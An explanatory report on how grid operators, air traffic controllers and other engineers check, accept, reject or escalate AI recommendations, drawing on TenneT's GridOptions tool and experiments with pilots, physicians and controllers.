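# How engineers accept, reject and escalate AI recommendations in safety-critical work

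## The decision chain and the engineer's place in it

Many of the people who run power grids, railways, air traffic, drilling rigs and industrial plants now receive recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) software. The software forecasts loads, flags equipment that may fail, proposes solutions to problems and drafts documents for an engineer to sign. These settings are safety-critical, meaning a bad decision can injure people, wreck equipment or cut off a service that a whole region depends on. In most of these settings, a person still decides whether to follow the software's recommendations.

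An engineer rarely makes a technical decision alone. The decision passes through a sequence of people and systems, called the decision chain, from the first signal to the action and the record of it. An AI output enters the chain as a recommendation if it proposes or implies an action. A forecast that a power line will overload is a recommendation even if the software offers no remedy, because someone now has to decide whether to act.

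### One overload, from forecast to switch

A power line that carries too much current overheats, expands and sags, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. Its share of the power then moves to neighbouring lines, which can also overload. Grid companies guard against this by running the network so that it survives the loss of any one component, a standard known as N-1. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis on the Dutch grid company TenneT, Koster (2025) explains that planners therefore count only about half of the physical capacity as usable. So a forecast "overload" often means that a line would overload if another component failed.

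Koster watched eight operators in a TenneT control room over two half-shifts and talked with four of them. The case below and its times are invented, but the roles are the ones Koster describes.

At seven in the morning, forecasting software predicts that by two in the afternoon solar power will push a regional line past its N-1 limit. GridOptions, an AI tool that TenneT's operators can consult, offers several plans to relieve the congestion. The regular operator, who looks after that region, sees the warning first. Regular operators follow set procedures and handle simple congestion themselves, often under supervision. This case looks complicated, so the regular operator escalates it to the senior operator, who oversees the whole network. Escalating means passing a case to someone with more authority or different expertise before acting. If the problem crossed into another company's grid,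 operating rules would already have named a lead operator, according to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), an article by researchers and the companies that run grids, railways and airspace.

The senior operator has three broad choices. The operator can change the connections inside a substation, which reroutes the power and costs little. The operator can also pay a producer to generate less, which the industry calls redispatch, but this takes time because TenneT has to communicate at length with outside companies. Or the operator can wait, since falling electricity prices or a change in the weather may remove the problem.

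Software helps most with rerouting, because the number of possible layouts grows so quickly. In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) studied a part of TenneT's network with only seven controllable substations. Reconfiguring one substation gave about 200 valid layouts, two gave about 15,000, and three gave about 600,000. Checking those 600,000 at one second each would take about a week. In their simulation, no single change cleared the overloads, but a trained AI agent found plans with two or three changes that did.

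Each remedy has its own deadline, which Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide. It is the time by which the remedy must take effect, minus the time it needs to work. If the remedy must take effect by 2 p.m., the senior operator has until noon to order a redispatch that takes two hours, or until 1:45 p.m. to order switching that takes fifteen minutes. Some deadlines are much tighter. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes a hypothetical operator who starts monitoring at 7:00 with a forecast of a possible incident around 8:30. Only one preventive action is available, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to take it.

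Suppose the senior operator picks a plan that reconfigures one substation. TenneT's operators make the final decision and initiate the switching themselves, although other people may do part of the work. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) mentions operators giving directions for a switching action by telephone. Substation staff have to know about the switching beforehand, because it is loud and can endanger anyone doing maintenance nearby. A crew that is not yet clear of the equipment can therefore delay it.

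With redispatch, the power producer could also have delayed it, depending on the state of the grid. TenneT recognises four grid states: normal, alert, emergency and blackout. In an alert, the company asks producers to reduce output and can buy out those who refuse. In an emergency, it instructs them to do so and doesn't need their consent. If nobody acts in time, protective equipment may disconnect the line.

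A control system normally logs that a breaker opened, and when. The operator's reasons for choosing that plan, and what the AI was showing on the screen at the time, are harder to recover afterwards. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), a report for the trade publication Utility Dive, thinks most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

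### What the software produces and how people respond

In the overload case, the AI system produces a forecast and a set of options. AI systems also produce other kinds of output, and the person who receives them has a different task for each kind.

| Kind of output | Example from a grid | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A warning that a line is nearing its limit | Find the cause and a remedy |
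| Forecast | Expected load on every line for the next day | Judge whether a problem is coming, and whether it matters |
| Ranked options | Several switching plans with their trade-offs | Choose one, or find a better one |
| Drafted document | A maintenance plan or calculation report, ready for signature | Check the contents and answer for them |
| Automatic action | The software reconfigures the substation itself | Notice if it was wrong, and undo it |

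Automatic action is much older than AI. The equipment that disconnects an overheated line follows a fixed rule, so engineers can state in advance exactly when it will operate. It is harder to predict when a system that has learned its behaviour from data will act.

People can respond to a recommendation in five ways: accept it, modify it, escalate it, override it (reject it and act on their own judgement), or leave the tool unopened. Non-use, the last of these, differs from an override because nobody has judged the recommendation. This matters when overrides are counted as a measure of trust, because a month without any may mean that the operators agreed with every plan or that nobody looked at the plans.

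Waiting does not fit neatly into this scheme. An operator who reads the warning at seven and is still watching the weather at eleven has not rejected anything. But once it is too late to choose any of the listed remedies, waiting has had the same effect as an override, whether or not the operator intended it.

### Four senses of responsibility

Writing about AI in control rooms tends to use the word "responsibility" loosely. Koster notes that operators need to verify the software's output because "the operator bears responsibility". *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents an AI assistant for grid operators that leaves the final decision to the human "to preserve human control and accountability". Neither phrase makes clear who would pay for the damage or whose career would suffer if the decision went wrong.

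Responsibility for the decision includes at least four separate things: who has the task of dealing with the overload; who must explain the decision afterwards to a manager, a regulator or an inquiry; who is legally liable and can face damages or a penalty imposed by a court or an authority; and who gets the blame from colleagues, the press or the public. Blame can occur with or without a legal finding.

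To see how these come apart, suppose the overload case ends badly. The forecast rested on stale weather data, the senior operator accepted the first plan on the list, and the rearranged network cut off a factory. The senior operator had the task. The duty to explain is already spread more widely: the senior operator can say why the plan looked sound, but probably only the people who maintain the forecasting system can say why the forecast was wrong, and the company may have to answer to its regulator for both. Liability depends on the country and the contracts. Many legal systems make an employer answer for damage that its staff cause at work, so the factory's lawyers would probably pursue the grid company, which might then turn to the software supplier. Blame could still settle on the operator whose name stands beside the switching command. (The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person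 in that position, blamed for a system over which they had little control, a moral crumple zone.)

If the software had carried out the switching by itself, nobody on shift would have been assigned to choose the plan, though someone might have been assigned to watch. The people who configured the system and approved its use would have to do most of the explaining, but it is much less clear that they would be blamed.

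### Assistance, teaming and automatic action

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) splits a decision into four stages: gathering information, putting it together, selecting an action and carrying it out. Software can do a lot at one stage and nothing at the next, so who has which task depends on how the engineer and the software divide the work at each stage.

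In assistance mode, the AI informs or proposes, and a human makes and carries out every decision. GridOptions works this way. Koster and colleagues point out that information then flows only from the software to the operator, who cannot tell the software that a plan is right except for one substation.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues use "human-AI teaming" to mean that the operator and the software respond to each other. In their design, an operator fixes the layout of one substation, has the software recalculate around that choice, checks the remaining congestion, and repeats. They based the design on two sessions in TenneT's control room, but it is a proposal, and no one has yet observed an operator working a shift with it. They want evidence that the current GridOptions is reliable, robust and explainable before TenneT tries anything more ambitious.

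At the far end, the software decides and acts. Mussi and colleagues describe a railway version in which the system monitors trains, detects conflicts, reschedules and carries out the new plan. Human supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains take priority and how long a delay must be before the system reacts. People must be able to take back control if something fails.

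Mussi and colleagues use the term "management by consent" for an arrangement between these two, in which the AI acts only after a human approves. On an organisation chart this resembles assistance mode, since a person says yes in both. In assistance mode, though, the operator also carries out the switching step by step and can notice a mistake at each step, whereas management by consent requires only one approval. Mussi and colleagues also caution that regulators increasingly demand human oversight, while the extent to which people can provide it remains an open question.

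### Seconds, hours and weeks

An air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging may have only seconds to judge a suggested heading and give it to a pilot, which leaves almost no time to escalate. Airlines, airports and air forces all have a say in how the airspace is run, but the final decision typically rests with one controller or supervisor. Supervisors have longer to decide when to split or merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage. They have minutes if a colleague falls ill, and an hour or two if they know a military exercise will close part of the airspace.

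Railway controllers work on a similar timescale, with minutes to respond to an accident and up to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction.

Grid operators often have more time. Koster and colleagues distinguish decisions made in real time, within the day and a day ahead, and they found that operators become more certain about a problem as the time to deal with it shrinks. A day ahead, the operator has hours to examine a plan, but weather forecasts may disagree so much that committing to any plan is premature. Close to real time, the problem is clear but there is little time to study it. Faster software helps only up to a point. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* produces its recommendations in under three seconds, so the slow steps are reading them, checking them and making telephone calls.

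Maintenance and design decisions take weeks or longer. A model may flag a transformer as likely to fail, or an engineer may use a model to study whether the grid can supply a new data centre. Engineers have time to inspect the equipment, repeat the calculation by another method or ask a specialist. But many people handle the decision, and the one who accepted the forecast may have changed jobs before anyone learns whether it was right. A good record therefore matters more here than when the same person sees the warning, acts and watches the result.

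### Who the engineers are, and how far AI has come

Mussi and colleagues call the people in grid control rooms engineers, and the name fits their work because they run studies, make plans and solve problems that no protocol covers. Their training varies more. Koster found that many TenneT operators had started as field workers at substations. Some held higher vocational degrees, and fewer had been to university. TenneT trains all of them internally because no outside course matches the job. In the narrow sense, an engineer is a licensed professional who directs technical work and signs to take responsibility for it. American licensing rules call this duty responsible charge. A good deal of the experimental evidence on how experts treat automated advice comes from air traffic controllers, who are engineers in neither sense, and some comes from nurses. Applying this evidence to a maintenance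 engineer or a bridge designer requires an extra inference.

Even the authorities that supervise these people find it hard to say how many of them work with AI. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, noting that the extent of use "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. Known uses there include predicting outages and electricity use, and analysing drone images of vegetation. In South Carolina, the utility Santee Cooper is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its finance chief said the company wanted to automate routine work while leaving accountability with people. The company also plans to let AI agents run some multi-step processes on their own, but declined to say which.

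The use of AI is also growing in grid planning. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection, the process of connecting new plants and large users to the grid. Larson (2026) writes in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools for interconnection and for supporting operators in real time.

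There are fewer examples of AI in use inside the control room. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI decision support in the control rooms of transmission companies was "still in its infancy", with GridOptions among the first tools in use. AI4REALNET, the European research project behind much of this work, was testing its systems in simulated grids, railways and airspace as of September 2025, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world Network operation*. Swiss Federal Railways has a control system that offers dispatchers routing options, and Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant, but such systems have traditionally relied more on conventional mathematical optimisation than on machine learning. Air traffic supervisors still split and merge sectors without an integrated decision-support system.

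Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) give a more dramatic picture in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid and keeping transport safe, and they expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. The examples from the utilities are consistent with this for forecasting, inspection and planning. There is much less evidence about the last steps in the chain, where someone opens a breaker or turns an aircraft, and most of it still describes a person making the decision.

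## How grid operators read and check a recommendation

GridOptions, the tool from the overload case, lists its recommended switching plans in a table. Researchers have recorded how TenneT's operators go through its screens. Before acting on a plan, an operator has to compare it with the others, see what each would do to the lines, and find out which switches someone would have to operate. The operator also has to check whatever the tool leaves out of its calculation, so it helps to know how the tool arrives at a plan.

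### How GridOptions finds its plans

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which covered nine controllable substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where capacity is short and demand to connect solar parks is high. Inside a substation, the lines meet at thick conductors called busbars. A switch called a busbar coupler joins two busbars, and opening it splits the substation electrically, so power takes different routes through the network. TenneT's operators prefer to keep every coupler closed if the grid allows it, and this is the tool's default strategy. A strategy is a network layout for every time step of the coming day, and it may keep one layout throughout or switch between several.

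The software first calculates the power flows for every permitted layout at every time step, both with all components working (N-0) and with any one component out of service (N-1). It uses a simplified calculation that is fast enough to cover every case. It ignores layouts with more than three open couplers and discards any layout in which a single failure would cut off part of the network. From the rest, it keeps the layouts that stay within safe limits for the longest stretches of the day.

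The software then chains these layouts into strategies. It scores each strategy on five measures, all of which should be low: the N-0 loading, the N-1 loading, the number of moments at which someone has to switch, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching between one layout and the next. It gives each measure a weight, adds them up and finds the path through the day with the lowest total. It repeats this with many randomly drawn sets of weights, which represent different priorities. In an invented example, one layout keeps a line at 98% of its limit all day, and changing to another at noon would bring the afternoon loading down to 85%. The best path keeps the first layout if switching has a heavy weight, but changes at noon if high loading does.

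Finally, the software groups similar strategies and picks representatives from each group, leaving about 20 to 30 strategies for a given day. It recalculates their power flows with the more exact simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations. Most of this is search and optimisation rather than machine learning, which the paper mentions only as a way to speed up later versions. A bad plan would therefore be more likely to come from a wrong forecast or a missing constraint than from a pattern the software had learned badly.

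Viebahn and colleagues give two main reasons for offering several plans. The objectives conflict, and the operator may know something that was not available when the calculation ran. They also wanted operators to accept the tool. TenneT's operators were used to software that pointed out problems, and the developers did not assume they would also trust software that proposed solutions. A later paper adds a third reason, that showing the evidence for and against a range of options should reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool. The paper classes GridOptions as "evaluative AI". *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI that presents competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation.

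The first deployment gave operators less choice than the design allows. It used a fixed shortlist of plans because operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, and a new set every day risked overloading them. The full calculation also took too long. The team expected to revise the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. The tool recalculated the line loadings each day, but operators already knew most of the plans.

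The first version also left voltage out of its objectives. The screen marked switches that nobody could operate remotely, but the search did not exclude plans that needed them. Such gaps are common in this kind of software. de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, summarise an interview study of European grid companies. The study found that many promising academic tools for choosing network layouts fail in practice because they leave out constraints such as voltage limits, whether a switch can be operated, and coordination with neighbouring grids.

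### Twenty steps, from opening the tool to the switches

For the later paper, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) recorded three senior operators working with GridOptions in the control room. The researchers used the Joint Control Framework, which places each act of perceiving, deciding and doing on a timeline, and counted twenty steps in three stages.

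The operator starts by deciding to analyse the next day's congestion, then opens the tool, decides which day and which version of the data to use, and selects it. Only this selection changes which data the tool displays, and every later click opens another view of the same data. If the operator picks an outdated version, all the tables that follow will be wrong in the same way, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

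The operator identifies the problem in steps 5 to 10. They first look at an overview of the default strategy, which shows the highest line loading for each time step and turns yellow or red above certain thresholds. Once they have found the congested hours, they open a detailed table to see which lines or transformers would overload and how their loadings compare. The screen doesn't show an alternative plan yet, so the operator has to form a view of the problem before seeing any proposed solution.

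Problem solving takes the remaining ten steps. The operator decides that the grid needs a remedy, adds the proposed strategies to the overview, compares them and picks the most promising. The operator then examines that plan the same way as the default strategy, by opening its detailed table and reading the loading of individual lines. This is the main check on the plan within the tool, and it could show that the plan relieves one line by overloading another. In the last two steps, the operator opens a drawing of the substation and reads which switches have to change. The drawing uses the same graphical design as the operators' main control system.

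The three operators almost always followed this sequence. The only steps they sometimes skipped were the last two, because they already knew which switches the plan involved. This makes sense when the shortlist rarely changes, but an operator working from memory could miss a revision to a familiar plan.

### What the 2025 evaluation measured

The recordings were the second part of the evaluation. In the first part, the tool's eight users, all senior operators, filled in a questionnaire and worked through eleven small tasks.

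| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 | Eleven guided tasks, scored by whether the operator needed help |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Questionnaire on confidence in AI tools and acceptance of them |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | Standard ten-item questionnaire |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 | Self-rated effort, time pressure and frustration |
| Match with the expected sequence | 100 | 3 | Recorded steps compared with the designers' expectations |

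Everyone in the user group took part, so the first two scores describe the whole group rather than a sample. Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked a question only when they reached the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. A score of 90 therefore means that the operators could navigate the tool, but the tasks did not measure whether they chose good plans.

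The trust score of 69 is harder to interpret. It could be too high or too low, depending on how often the plans are sound, which the evaluation did not measure. The operators had little experience with AI tools, felt neutral about relying on them and were positive about their potential.

The workload and usability scores need more caution. The researchers chose two of the three operators because they had done excellently in the first part, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not distort the results, and added a third who had done less well as a comparison. All three rated the workload as minimal, but they were trying out the tool in a dedicated session, which is less demanding than a shift with several overloads at once. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that stress might change the results.

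They also acknowledge a larger gap, that the tool never offered a poor plan during the test. The evaluation shows that operators can find the line loadings and the switching actions, but not that they would notice an unsafe plan. The perfect match with the expected sequence doesn't show this either, since an operator who glances at a table can go through the same twenty steps as one who studies it for five minutes. AI4REALNET, which funded the work, has since set out a wider evaluation framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. According to CORDIS, it includes simulated failures and cyberattacks.

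### Checking against the rest of the control room

The checks inside GridOptions all depend on the same forecast. Operators test that forecast outside the tool, as Koster often saw at TenneT. The operators there compared GridOptions' options with their own judgement, but it was one source among many. Forecasts came out only every one to three hours, without a reason for any predicted problem, so the operators came up with explanations and looked for evidence. For example, they might compare a load forecast with expected electricity prices, because producers cut their output when prices fall. They also checked the weather, the maintenance schedule and how much producers had declared they would generate. To test an idea about the grid itself, they ran a "study", a simulation based on the grid's current state.

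In one case that Koster followed step by step, an operator saw a line's loading rise to 110%. TenneT's operators sometimes tolerate N-1 loadings of 100 to 120% for a while, since this is only 50 to 60% of the physical capacity. The operator kept watching and looked for nearby equipment that could relieve the line. The forecast showed no congestion there. When the loading reached 120% and set off alarms, the operator worked out two ways to reroute the power and ran a study of each, but neither relieved the line enough. Redispatch would take too long, and a forced shutdown was too risky. The operator then considered isolating a section of the grid, which would clear the overload but leave that area without a backup if something else failed. A study confirmed both effects, and the operator isolated the section.

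With the line safe for the moment, the operator arranged for two producers to cut their output by a total of 50 megawatts and began looking for the cause. One facility that had declared it would produce nothing was producing 70 megawatts.

GridOptions plays no part in Koster's account of this episode, but a plan it calculated from that forecast would have looked sound in every table. The operator found the error by comparing the declared output with the measured output, and both figures came from outside the tool.

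This kind of checking takes a lot of time and attention, according to Koster, and the grid stays at risk until the operator settles on a remedy. At the busiest moments, some operators watched only the loading bars on the shared display. Faster computers can help with part of this. TenneT has built a new platform that cuts grid security calculations from minutes to seconds, according to LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026). But in Koster's case the operator also had to search through several separate systems for the one figure that didn't fit.

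Koster observed a single day's work in a room where recording was forbidden. The observations show the kinds of checks operators make, but not how often they make them or how often the checks catch an error.

An older American experiment suggests how burdensome checking can be when a tool suits its users poorly. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an early prototype called ACAT in a replica control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as described in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. ACAT used a neural network to recommend ways of protecting a grid against the loss of a component. A single participant worked through seven scenarios with and without it.

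The participant reported that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified places in the grid by number, but operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation. ACAT also too readily proposed cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. In five of the seven scenarios, the participant trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every measure.

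The advice was still sometimes useful. In one scenario of medium difficulty, the participant took nearly twice as long with ACAT as without it and made more checks, but found a solution that needed only about half as much intervention in the grid. The participant's trust in ACAT remained low. Because it had one participant and used a prototype from 2022, the experiment can't show how good current software is. The numbering problem is still instructive because it was unrelated to the quality of the advice. TenneT's developers worked with operators throughout and copied the drawings the operators already used, which may partly explain why their tool scored so well on workload.

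### Do several options lead to better checking?

The argument for evaluative AI is that people have to think about a problem when they receive several answers, but tend to look for reasons to accept an answer when it is the only one they receive. No one has tested this with grid operators. The closest experiments, with pilots and doctors, give the idea only limited support.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to decide where to divert in three simulated incidents. Every pilot had a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and other details. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. One group also received recommendations once the incident began. For the second group, the software instead highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, which the researchers call continuous support.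 The third group had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations during the incident, and the fourth had only the table.

In the last incident, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the software's first choice was Hanover. Other flights bound for Hamburg would also be heading to Hanover, the usual alternative, but the software took no account of traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI ignored anything not shown in the table. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations still chose Hanover without considering traffic. So did four of the eight with continuous support, three of the eight with both, and one of the eight with the plain table. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant, and with such small groups its size is very uncertain.

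The pilots who were given recommendations did worst, but this is weaker support for evaluative AI than it first appears. Their software marked up to three airports and showed the criteria behind its ranking, so they could see how several options scored, and most of them still didn't ask what the criteria left out. GridOptions has a similar layout, so an operator could make the same mistake with a plan that looks good on all five objectives but causes a voltage problem.

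Some runways were slightly wet, which pilots with the plain table dismissed as harmless or didn't mention. When the software highlighted this in red, many pilots found it hard to ignore, even though they also considered it harmless. The colour alone may have pushed some of them towards Hanover, even without a recommendation.

The pilots who avoided the trap had usually thought for themselves. Three pilots in the recommendations group set the advice aside, and two of them were the only ones in the group who thought of the traffic. Recommendations could still help pilots who had their own plan. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots who had used continuous support beforehand often had an airport in mind already. A matching recommendation let them decide about 80 seconds faster than pilots who had only recommendations, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The pilots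 also worked alone, whereas airliners have two pilots who can question each other.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that directly compares one recommendation with several. In it, 228 American critical care physicians read cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the AI's advice on them was often poor. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw treatments to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five specialists had rated all the possible treatments in advance.

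Physicians given a single AI recommendation chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those given options to consider, 42.9% for those given options to avoid and 47.1% for those without AI. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that one recommendation is better than several. But it is evidence against the claim that several are better than one, because physicians given options to consider did barely better than those without AI.

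Many physicians who saw a single recommendation used it as a starting point. Always following it would have led them to a best treatment only 31.8% of the time, so obedience does not explain why the single recommendation did well. When the advice was poor, they tended to move to a neighbouring treatment, for instance by accepting the proposed amount of fluid but changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. They did this much less often when the advice was good. Physicians who saw several options were more inclined to pick one from the list, and they did so about as readily when the list was poor. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that comparing the options took attention away from the patient.

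This result applies only partly to GridOptions, because the medical software ranked every treatment by a single measure, the predicted risk of death, whereas GridOptions shows how its plans differ on several objectives. Grid operators also see the same plans repeatedly, while the physicians were seeing each list for the first time. Still, the two experiments together suggest that a longer list doesn't improve checking by itself. It seems to matter more whether people have thought about the problem before they see the advice, and whether they feel free to change it. GridOptions does better on the first point than the second, because its operators study the congestion before they bring up any plans but can't ask it to rework part of a plan.

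Another approach is to have the AI comment on the person's own plan. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025) compared this with ordinary recommendations in an investment task. Comments fitted people's own thinking better and led to slightly better outcomes, while recommendations gave them more new ideas for less effort. A companion paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), reports that people who received recommendations tended to blame the AI for disappointing results, while those who received comments felt more ownership of their decisions. It also suggests that help may work best when someone has a rough plan and is still weighing it up. However, the participants were choosing investments, and their slightly better results don't show that they checked the AI's output more carefully.

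Control rooms already have a simple way to test an operator's own ideas. When the operator in Koster's case thought of two ways to reroute the power, the simulation software calculated what each would do, and the operator dropped both. The first version of GridOptions could not do this. Viebahn and colleagues list it as a possible extension that would let operators run new power-flow calculations from the dashboard.

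## Why recommendations are rejected or left unused

Operators may reject a recommendation they have checked, even if nothing is wrong with it. Many control-room problems have several safe solutions, and experienced operators tend to prefer one. Researchers in air traffic control have tried to measure how much resistance to automated advice comes from differences between the system's way of solving a problem and the operator's. They call the degree of match between the two strategic conformance.

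### Advice secretly copied from the controllers

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) first reported an experiment that tested whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved problems exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers recorded the controllers' own solutions and presented them as the machine's. Westin's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), also describes the experiment.

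Sixteen professional air traffic controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. They had two and a half years' experience on average, and three were still finishing their training. In the first week, each handled sixteen short traffic scenarios without any advice. Every scenario contained one planned conflict, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, and several other aircraft as a distraction. The researchers made the sixteen scenarios from four originals, rotating each one to make four versions and renaming the entry and exit points so that the controllers wouldn't notice the repetition.

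The controllers could turn an aircraft, change its speed or both. Over the next two weeks, the researchers converted the recorded solutions into recommendations. In the fourth week, the same controllers returned and worked with what they believed was an automated aid. As each conflict developed, the aid displayed a new heading or speed for one aircraft, and the controller had fifteen seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the recommendations were the controller's own earlier solution to the same scenario. The other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently, for example by slowing one aircraft where the controller had turned the other. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

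They accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues', and they responded about a second faster to their own. The more surprising result is that they rejected their own solution in 64 of 256 cases, or 25%. (A project page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives the slightly lower figure of 61.)

The colleagues' solutions were safe too, yet the controllers rejected 43% of them. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that a recommendation was bad. The percentages don't apply directly to a working control centre. The researchers told the controllers that every recommendation would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. These instructions may well have increased rejections.

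The amount of traffic affected acceptance as much as style did. Controllers accepted 75% of recommendations in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure. If so, a tool's acceptance rate can rise simply because its users are busier.

### Why controllers might reject their own solutions

The controllers may have changed their minds. They always did the scenarios without advice first, so they may have learned better solutions by the fourth week. They may also have been inconsistent all along or disliked taking advice from a machine, or the display may not have made the advice clear enough. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) examined inconsistency, bias and display design with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees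 and five experienced.

To test for inconsistency, the researchers had all fourteen controllers solve the same conflict four times, mixed in with other scenarios. In the conflict, two aircraft were crossing at right angles. Seven controllers always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other, four always steered it in front, and three varied. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. So a controller can consistently pass behind without consistently choosing which aircraft to turn. This could explain some of the rejections at Shannon, because an exact replay copies even details that the controller might choose differently on another day.

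The controllers also misjudged their own habits. Seven of them consistently solved the conflict by sending aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, nobody described that solution, and four described the reverse. A tool built around what experts say they do may therefore give advice that the same experts reject.

The test for bias used only the five experienced controllers. The researchers told them that some recommendations came from another controller and others from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, which left almost no rejections to compare. Two people said in the questionnaire that they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with. The controllers rated solutions attributed to a human as somewhat safer and closer to their own way of working than identical solutions attributed to automation.

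The nine trainees tested two versions of the display, a diagram that shows which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. They found the fuller version easier to understand, but accepted advice equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. This difference is in the same direction as the Shannon result but could easily be chance. Of the three explanations, inconsistency has the most support, while the test for bias was too small to be conclusive.

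### Trials with a trained model

Replays imitate a controller perfectly, which real software can't do. A later European project, MAHALO, tried to get close with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report the project's trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analyse the results from 32 of them. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew up design guidelines from the trials in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They give the number of operational controllers as 36 in the text and 35 in the summary.

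Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. A few weeks later, the same controllers received three kinds of advice on two of those conflicts. Personal advice was based on the controller's own habits, and group advice on the habits of the controllers as a whole. Optimised advice was designed to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of habits. The recordings contained too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so the researchers derived the personal advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

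The controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees or make a larger change. In Sweden they could also reject it. After each response, they rated how much they agreed with the advice.

| Trial | Conflict | Advice with the highest agreement | Separation the optimised advice aimed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | A | Optimised | 6.6 nautical miles |
| Italy | B | No clear overall difference | 7.7 nautical miles |
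| Sweden | A | Personal and optimised | 10.7 nautical miles |
| Sweden | B | Personal and group | 10.5 nautical miles |

Controllers did not respond better to personal advice everywhere, although the Shannon experiment would lead one to expect it. One reason may be that most controllers had varied their own solutions, so the personal advice was based on weak patterns. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it proposed a small, early turn, while in Sweden it came later and left much more space between the aircraft than the five nautical miles that controllers normally have to maintain. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the software's generally reacted better to the optimised advice. Cocchioni and colleagues therefore suggest personalising the separation distance. A tool could then search for an efficient solution within the margin each controller prefers,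 without copying everything else that controller does.

The trials also varied how much the software explained. At the lowest level it showed only the new heading, at the next it added a diagram of the conflict, and at the highest it added text that included its target separation. Controllers did not accept more advice when given more explanation, and if anything they accepted less. Westin and colleagues think this is because controllers could now see when the software's target separation differed from their own. They argue that explanations should help people make an informed decision, even if that decision is to reject the advice.

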